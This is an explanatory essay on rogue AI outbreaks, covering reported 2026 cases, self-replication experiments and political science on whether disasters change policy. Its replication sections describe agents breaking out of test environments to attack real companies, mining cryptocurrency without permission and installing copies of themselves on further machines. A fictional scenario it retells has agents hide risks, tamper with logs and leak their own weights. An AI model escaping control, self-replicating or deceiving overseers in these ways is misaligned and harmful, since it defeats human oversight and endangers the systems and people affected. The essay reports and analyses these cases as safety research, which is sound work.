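# Would a rogue AI outbreak galvanize governments or become routine?

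## What would a rogue AI outbreak be, and has one happened?

A rogue AI outbreak is the spread of AI agents that keep themselves running outside anyone's control. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, log in to accounts, send messages and sometimes spend money. Normally, the person or company paying for the machine an agent runs on can switch the agent off. In an outbreak, nobody could switch off all the agents, because they would have found their own machines, and shutting down one copy would leave the others running.

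As of December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed a rogue AI outbreak, but the idea became much less speculative that year. AI agents being tested broke into real companies' systems, criminals began using attack software that runs without supervision, and researchers got models to install working AI systems on one machine after another. It is much less clear how governments and the public would respond to a real outbreak. It might serve as a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act against a larger AI danger, and lead to firm controls. Or outbreaks might be normalized, meaning that people would come to accept the recurring harm as routine, as they did with spam.

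### What would count

In an early evaluation of language model agents, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called the underlying ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent acquires resources, copies itself and copes with new problems it meets in the wild. Autonomous replication means that an AI system installs working copies of itself on further machines without human help. A self-sustaining agent obtains the computing power, access or money it needs to keep running without human help. An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. A program could copy itself widely and still depend on its author's paid account with an AI company, so closing the account would stop it. An agent that earned enough to rent its own server could last for years and never make a copy. An outbreak needs both abilities, and the population grows only if each copy, on average, sets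 up more than one successor before somebody removes it.

The copy need not include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which make very large files. The post *personality self replicators* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out that small text files of about 50 kilobytes define OpenClaw and similar agents. Such an agent could spread by copying those files and calling a model that somebody else runs. It would meet the definition for as long as it kept finding access to a model, though the company serving the model could cut it off. A population that carried its own weights would not depend on such a company.

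News coverage in 2026 used the word "rogue" for several things that fall short of an outbreak. The mildest is an agent that exceeds its task. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* mentions that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This was embarrassing, but the harm stops when the session ends. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an experimental agent that came a little closer. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that it had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. To start an outbreak, the agent would have had to spend the money from mining on computers its owners could not reach, and then repeat the process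 from there.

Agents that break out of tests have caused more alarm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's test environment was connected by mistake and its prompt told the model there was no connection. Either incident would have counted as an outbreak if the agents had installed working copies of themselves elsewhere and those copies had kept running after the developer ended the run.

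Criminals who run autonomous attack tools differ again, because they intend the damage. On 16 November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described the clearest case so far, a system named exploit_agent that its analysts had found on an exposed server. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, inferred which flaw the update had closed, wrote an attack on sites that had not yet updated, and launched it. No human approved the steps, and Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence.

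The server also held data stolen from victims, and there were signs that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google did not say who the operator was or how many organizations were hit, and NDTV notes that Google did not link the stolen data to any exploit the system had written. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that Russian-language comments in the configuration do not reliably prove the attack's origin. There is good evidence that the attack was fully automated, but its success rate is unknown.

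Similar tools are in wider use. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent framework, against banks, government bodies and technology firms since at least August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). These tools carry out attacks on their own but depend on people for everything else. Neither NDTV nor TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* lists copying itself onto a victim's machine among exploit_agent's functions. It would become an outbreak if it kept finding machines and model access after its operator lost interest or went to prison. Some of what it would need is already sold on a black market, so far run by people. TechRadar reports that thieves stole companies' cloud and AI quotas in 2026, running up fraudulent bills above $100,000 a day, and that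 the stolen access is traded.

### Replication in the laboratory

Evidence on whether agents could sustain themselves and spread comes from experiments, and as recently as 2025 it was reassuring. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests covering four abilities: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights from its developer, installing them on new computers and staying there. The best models of the time passed many of the tests but posed no credible threat of self-replication. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) added that even a model that passed every test might fail to complete the whole sequence.

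In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research tested the whole process, from break-in to replication. They told each agent to break into a named server and set up a working AI model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded only if the installed model answered queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. None of these models can access its own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, meaning that anyone can download and run it. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts. The counts exclude refusals, which were frequent for some models: GPT-5.4 declined in 46 of 82 runs.

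Air and colleagues then started the same small Qwen model in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each server had a different security flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened.

Every machine in that chain had an expensive graphics processor, and few servers that face the internet do. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of Toronto, describes a worm that doesn't need one on every machine. A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. This one put a full open-weight model on any machine with a suitable processor, and weaker machines sent their queries to the stronger ones. In 15 seven-day runs on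 an isolated network of 33 machines, it gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. It reached as many as seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. A conventional worm can be stopped by patching the fixed list of flaws it carries, but this one could look for another way in. It also needed no account that an AI company could close.

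Anthropic went further, arguing in a post of 12 October 2026 that a population of agents might not need data-centre chips at all. It linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Google's open-weight model Gemma across them. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* lists a version with 26 billion parameters among the models in the study. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, a figure from Anthropic's post that Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) repeats. A token is a word or part of one, so a page of text would take roughly half an hour.

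In a separate experiment on spread, models had to scan a network, move to a new device, get an AI model running there and repeat the cycle. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight test machines in four of five trials. The Russian report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) details the weaker results of smaller models. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of device but could not complete the cycle. Copies could also pass notes to their successors about what had worked, and with this help Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones.

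The GLM-5.2 result is narrower than it sounds because the model did not copy itself. No TV box could hold a model that large, so GLM-5.2 worked from a server elsewhere and set up a much smaller model, a version of Llama, on the devices it reached. The researchers had also left the network ports unlocked, and Anthropic itself called the outcome an "upper bound on real-world success", as Freedom Bunker notes. Anthropic's warning therefore depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate. If they do, one that fits on cheap devices could replicate by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

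### What the experiments leave open

In all three studies, the researchers supplied things that an outbreak would have to find. Palisade's targets each had one planted flaw, login details within reach and no intrusion detection. Air and colleagues did not test what they think is probably the main obstacle in the wild, which is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. The Toronto team seeded its network with flaws and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the Toronto experiment and finds it stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It adds that patching, isolating machines and revoking stolen credentials still interrupt the worm's spread.

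How fast copies are removed matters as much as how fast they spread. Anthropic expects a replicator on cheap devices to double its numbers in a matter of days. Mirai hijacked home routers and cameras in 2016, and *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that a quarantine by internet providers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days. At a steady rate, that halves the infected population about every four days. A replicator facing a similar clean-up would die out if it doubled once a week but keep growing if it doubled every two days. Nobody has measured which rate a real one would be closer to.

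Because the models had explicit instructions, Air and colleagues measured only whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability), not whether it tries (propensity). The findings they cite on propensity are mixed. In one study, over half the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. For now, a person who launches a worm and loses control of it seems a more likely source of a first outbreak than a model that starts replicating on its own.

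Anthropic's study drew the sharpest criticism. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. He found the technical paper interesting but saw "vendor exaggeration" in it. Anthropic argues that a self-replicating AI like this would have no central point to shut off, and could work out how to handle unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware needs a human programmer to do.

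The suspicion about motive is fair, since Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after the post, and the result reflects badly on its rivals' open-weight models. But motive cannot explain the Palisade and Toronto results, which came months earlier from other groups and point the same way. The complaint about the evidence is harder to answer. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a standard study of Mirai, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer, because the experiment did not put a full copy of the agent on each device, and that the break-in was trivial. He still expects self-replicating models to arrive. It is also unclear how much a population of them could do. According to the Russian report, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of more than two million machines would have the computing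 power of about 40 AI chips.

Copying an AI system from machine to machine is no longer the hard part, at least in a laboratory. No one has yet shown that an AI system can find machines outside one and keep control of them. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Geo News (2026) that the likelihood of autonomous spread is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

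No case has been confirmed outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Anthropic stated that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The case Google discovered in November is serious, but it has an operator. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately comforting, since a slowly spreading population on neglected TV boxes could go unnoticed for some time. To confirm one, investigators would have to find copies on machines that nobody gave them, watch those copies set up new ones, and establish that no person was directing or paying for them. That last step may be the hardest, because a worm whose owner sends it no commands looks much like one without an owner.

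### From crackdown to acceptance

Anthropic, as quoted by Cybernews, advises people to harden their systems against replicators and also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". This advice covers much of the range of possible responses. Several outcomes lie between a crackdown and acceptance, and each would leave different evidence.

| Response | What would mark it |
|---|---|
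| Crackdown | Binding limits on who may rent computing power or publish model weights, with penalties that officials still enforce a year later |
| Repair | New security duties for device makers and internet providers, followed by a measured fall in infections |
| Temporary restraint | Developers pause or delay models, then resume on terms they set themselves |
| Defensive build-up | Spending on AI-run cyber defence climbs while the rules on agents stay as they were |
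| Acceptance | Infections hold at a steady level, firms budget and insure against them, and a fresh outbreak no longer brings hearings or emergency orders |

A country could end up with more than one of these. They would be hard to tell apart in the first weeks, because hearings, stern statements and short pauses are easy to arrange and could come before any of them. A better test is which measures remain in force after the news coverage ends. A rule also counts as a response only if the outbreak changed its content or brought it forward. Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords, for example, which Engadget cites as a defence against AI worms, was already law when Anthropic published its warning.

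## What do AI safety writers expect a warning shot to achieve?

Writers on AI safety have argued for years about whether a frightening event would lead to lasting measures. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) gave an early definition of a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects). His threshold was high, requiring more than half of those who had dismissed the risk to change their minds.

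On that definition a disaster that persuaded nobody would not be a warning shot at all. Most writers use the term more loosely, for an event that could persuade people, and then argue about whether it would. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. That requires five things to happen:

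1. An event occurs. An AI system does something alarming but the world survives it.
2. People notice the event and learn that an AI system was involved.
3. They read it as evidence of a larger danger.
4. People with power act.
5. Their action reduces the larger danger.

A rogue AI outbreak could fail as a warning in several ways. People might not notice it for months. Police might arrest whoever launched the first copy and treat the case as an ordinary crime. A government might take the outbreak seriously but respond with a strict law on device passwords, which would not make the next generation of models less dangerous.

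### The hopeful case

In 2020 Kokotajlo doubted that a sufficient warning shot would happen. His example of one was an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it. He thought few systems would be capable enough to scare people but too weak to succeed, and that a system in that range would probably realize this and wait. The exception he found most plausible was a system with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a tiny chance of success. He gave that a probability of about 5%.

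One reply to Kokotajlo was that his standard for a warning shot was too demanding, since an AI system can scare people without conquering a country. On this view, there would be plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. By his standard, according to the same reply, even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics.

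A toy model from the forum debate supports the expectation of clumsy failures. In it, a thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years they must prepare before an attack is likely to work. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after less than four years, so it fails and exposes the others. With only ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years, and with three, it has a fair chance of coming after enough preparation. The model assumes that the systems make their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one AI model might well all make the same mistake or all avoid it, in which case they would behave more like a single system.

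The first step looks much less doubtful since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The systems were nowhere near able to take over a country, and they failed in public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the company's models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the attack a warning shot that caused international concern but has still not had the attention it deserves.

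Another hopeful argument concerns the fourth step. With most hazards, politicians can wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives are not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war with a rival power and might not need a warning shot. Supporters of this view point to nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. But the example also weakens their case, because the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want disarmament after 1945, could not agree on terms, and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who fear for their lives may decide that it is safest to get ahead of their rivals.

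*AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. It presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that society is mostly not waking up yet but still expects politicians to crack down on AI companies once the danger becomes real.

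### The doubtful case

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a warning shot would fail at the point where governments have to act (*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, 2022). He treats COVID-19 as a practice run for an AI warning shot. In early 2021 he urged people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about both pandemics and AI, to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risk. His test was whether they could get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more infectious or lethal in order to study them.

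This should have been much easier than restricting AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research had only a handful of committed supporters, by Soares's account, and often ran on public money. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract. Yet campaigners against the research had managed "approximately nothing", he wrote. He argued that anyone who expects governments to respond sensibly to an AI warning shot has to explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

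The obvious weakness of this argument is that it rests on one case, COVID-19. Kokotajlo had heard only one good counterargument, that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the second is easier, so some hope remained ("10%?"). Other replies to Soares's post listed cases in which governments did act: the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Some of that action came before any disaster. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than all of these, and that governments would have to perform better than any government ever has. That may be right, but it is a different claim, namely that a shock can move governments (the fourth step) but would not move them far enough (the fifth).

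Soares may also have judged the test too early. One commenter replied that activists normally allow six to ten years for a major law, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices. A British participant concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence. By August 2025 Soares himself, writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, although there was little international coordination. A partial response after five years is better than none, but it would be little use against an AI danger that grew in months.

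*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligence that turned on humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to respond. It concludes that any clear disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, whose failure people can easily read as having nothing to do with superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to create a devastating bioweapon, for example, AI companies could say that misuse was the real danger all along and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that it was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a smarter model. Lesser signs, such as models trying to escape in laboratory tests, are even easier to dismiss, and each repeat is less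 newsworthy than the last.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This is a good reason to doubt that developers would learn much from a warning shot. It is a weaker reason to doubt that governments could act on one, because they can halt a project without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

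Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for a better outcome, in which politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster as their opportunity. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to how some American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks, even though the attacks were planned largely from Afghanistan.

Events in 2026 partly support this. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack as a case of a model going rogue. By September, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #185*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. So incidents with weaker systems did not keep superintelligence off the agenda. It is less certain that they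 put it there, because Mowshowitz gives much of the credit for the change in mood to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the danger. Introducing a bill also takes little effort from a legislator.

### Could a response to weak systems help against strong ones?

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how people would interpret a disaster, the response might still be useful. A law written for the wrong reason can create an inspectorate, a legal power or expertise that somebody later uses against a stronger system.

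*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, imagines a warning shot that leads to government oversight of advanced AI. A hospital network asks an AI agent to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the agent removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Researchers at the agent's developer read the logs and find that it knew of the risk and did not tell the engineers. After protests, Congress gives the Department of Energy access to the most advanced models' weights for national security tests and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. A few months later, Agent-4, a far more capable system from another company, comes under suspicion. The department oversees tests of Agent-4, and the president orders the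 company to shut it down.

The new powers let the government act, but its action is not enough. Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, so human scientists find the test results ambiguous. It has also let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later spreads its weights across the internet. The scenario is fiction, and its writers could decide how well Congress behaved. It does show that a government can build something useful against superintelligence without having superintelligence in mind.

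Some responses to an outbreak would be more useful than others against a more capable replicator. A government might set up a team with the legal authority and skill to clear agents off private machines, which could help against the later threat, at least for a while. A patch for the particular flaw that the first agents exploited would not help. A rush to build more powerful defensive AI could make the larger danger worse. A disaster that governments misread could therefore still lead to useful preparation, but whether it would be enough remains an open question.

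### Having proposals ready

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment that decides costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish what happened, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

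The two stories differ mostly in what was in place beforehand. In the AI Futures Project's version, the developer could read the agent's logs, and Congress had long been debating its bill. Elmore's victims had neither advantage. She thinks confusion is the normal result, and that a warning shot works only if it supplies evidence that people already know would confirm that AI is dangerous, they recognize it quickly, and it points to something they can do next. All three conditions depend on work that campaigners do before the event.

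Gwern, a widely read essayist, wrote in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a remark that a reader posted beneath Elmore's essay. People can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or a minor bug that is easily patched. Elmore had once regarded autonomous replication as the last good chance of a warning that people would heed, but she believes that AI has already passed that point. Such evidence might also do little to move sceptics. In a forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptical participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to raise their estimate to 1% if evaluators found a model able to replicate by itself and avoid shutdown, but most governments would still find a 1% risk easy to ignore.

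Others in the discussion proposed practical preparations, such as keeping finished policy proposals in reserve and getting to know officials before a policy window opens. One participant in the wider debate guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have had an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. The participant called the numbers very unreliable, but reasoned that a shock could do harm by making people more afraid without helping them understand the problem.

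### How likely is the whole chain?

People can be fairly optimistic about each step and still be pessimistic about the result. As an illustration, if each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding, independent of the others, the chance that all five succeed would be about 17% (0.7^5). Once an event has occurred, four steps remain and the chance rises to about 24%.

The steps are not independent. If 70% is the chance of each step once all the earlier ones have succeeded, 17% is still correct. If it is the chance of each step taken alone, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how the steps are linked. Preparation is one likely link. Suppose a country is equally likely to be well prepared, with a 90% chance at each step, or badly prepared, with a 50% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of completing all five is about 31%. That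 chance is 59% for a well-prepared country and 3% for a badly prepared one.

Other links between the steps lower the figure. The weak, clumsy systems most likely to cause an early incident also have the failures that are easiest to dismiss, so whatever makes the first step more likely may make the third less likely.

There may also be more than one warning shot. If four events each had an independent 24% chance of leading to effective action, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about two in three. But the events would not be independent, because much the same officials, companies and laws would be there each time. A country that did nothing after the first event is unlikely to act after the second, unless somebody has used the time in between to prepare a proposal.

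## When does an accident change policy?

Political scientists have long studied which disasters lead to new laws, looking at oil spills, air crashes, school shootings and nuclear accidents. They broadly agree that a frightening event rarely changes policy by itself. They differ on which other factors matter most and on how much of the change lasts once people stop paying attention.

### Getting onto the agenda

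John Kingdon set out the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He pictured three streams running through government at once. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe need action. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may have drafted years before there was a problem to attach them to. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the balance of interest groups and who holds office. A policy window is a brief period when somebody can join all three streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the model to the "garbage can" theory of organizations, in which problems, solutions and opportunities to make decisions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

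A disaster directly affects only the problem stream. Kingdon thought it needed an accompaniment, such as a recent similar event or an existing worry. A second crash soon after the first makes what could have looked like a fluke look like a trend. In Kingdon's interviews with transport specialists, air accidents came up only in 1979, after a mid-air collision in San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the next year (Birkland 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*).

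Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law passes than before, because anyone looking back can usually find three streams that met. Thomas Birkland, of North Carolina State University, tried to make part of it measurable. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1997 definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw.

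In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups then competed to widen the debate or contain it.

### From attention to lasting change

Policymakers much less often learn from a disaster, in the sense of working out why it happened and changing policy to prevent another. One clear success came after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, when Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues point out that a new law does not prove that anybody learned anything, because many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. Congress enacted 11 laws on COVID-19 between March and mid-August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. They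 dealt with the pandemic's effects, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic.

Birkland once argued that focusing events reveal the real causes of a disaster, but he now calls that theory "at best incomplete". After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were within its power to legislate. After the September 11 attacks, it passed the Patriot Act more than a year before the official commission of inquiry was created, and conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. These cases don't measure how often disasters lead to learning, but they do suggest that attention is common, legislation less common, and learning rarer still.

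Attention also fades, and the economist Anthony Downs thought it did so in a regular way. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic problems follows an issue-attention cycle and does not closely track how bad the problem is. Downs divided the cycle into five stages:

1. Before the public notices, conditions are already bad, and some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
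2. A dramatic event brings alarm, together with confidence that the country can soon fix the problem.
3. People realize what a real solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the harm.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, usually while a newer issue is reaching its own stage of alarm.
5. The issue attracts only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up in the meantime almost always persist.

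*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Housing was an exception, with about as much activity after its 1940s peak as before, and some of the rise elsewhere may reflect the general growth of federal government. The study mainly measured what officials did rather than what the public felt, so it is better evidence that institutions outlast a burst of activity than that the public gets bored.

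The same institutions can keep policy nearly stable for decades and then change it suddenly, a pattern Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call punctuated equilibrium. Their explanation is that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists. If one interest dominates such a community, it holds what they call a policy monopoly. A favourable public image protects the monopoly, and policy changes slowly. When the image worsens, outsiders get involved and attract others, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare this to dropping sand on a pile, where most landslides are small but some are huge. The trigger may be "a mighty blow" or a series of minor events that add up.

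Baumgartner and Jones's best evidence comes from yearly changes in 60 categories of American federal spending between 1947 and 2003. Tiny and very large changes were more common, and moderate ones less common, than in the rough bell curve that smooth adjustment to events would produce. This is good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but it does not show what sets off a jump, let alone whether a particular accident will. Still, if Baumgartner and Jones are right, an industry's reputation before an accident may matter as much as the accident's size.

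### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was the most serious at an American nuclear power plant. It did very little physical harm to people, but large changes in the industry followed. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They misread other instruments too, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

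The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed people living nearby to less radiation, on average, than a chest X-ray, and nobody died. But officials contradicted each other about the danger, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors urged it to send clearer instructions to its other customers, but 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident, the staff at Three Mile Island had still not received them.

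President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission put most of the blame on people and organizations rather than equipment. Operators had poor training and confusing procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plants, had failed to make sure they learned from earlier incidents. The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five but gave their chairman more power.

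The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It required better operator training, better control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and it stationed more inspectors permanently at plants. In December 1979 the utilities themselves founded and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. The managers of a badly run plant had to answer to their peers, who knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry. Operators around the world set up a similar body after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

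The decline in new US reactors, which many people also blame on the accident, began well before it. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and reactors took longer to build and cost much more than utilities had expected. Utilities then cancelled about 50 planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012.

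The industry had also lost its good reputation. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, recall that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later they were just as sure it was dangerous. By 1975 Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and handed regulation to the new NRC. Baumgartner and Jones concluded (quoted in Birkland) that by 1974 the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead". That overstates the decline, since utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1980 to about 110 in 1990. But they were right that new orders began to decline before Three Mile Island. The accident probably deepened that decline by adding requirements and delays to projects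 already in financial trouble.

The accident did more to bring about the safety reforms. Before it, the utilities had no inspection body of their own, and the failure to act on Davis-Besse suggests that better training was not coming either. But some of the reforms had been proposed or begun before the accident. A federal task force had recommended emergency planning zones of about ten miles around each plant in December 1978, and the NRC made them compulsory in 1980. The NRC had also already begun stationing inspectors at plants. Much as Kingdon would have expected, the accident gave officials a reason to adopt ideas that specialists had already worked out.

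The lack of visible damage at Three Mile Island made the accident easier for the nuclear industry to discuss. Nuclear companies were much more willing to talk about it than oil companies were to talk about the Exxon Valdez spill. After that spill, oil companies appeared before Congress less often, and when they did appear they avoided mentioning it by name. Birkland explains that nuclear companies could present Three Mile Island as a success in which backup systems had prevented a disaster. A company that had shut down most of an AI outbreak could make the same argument.

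### A slow outbreak that the company discloses late

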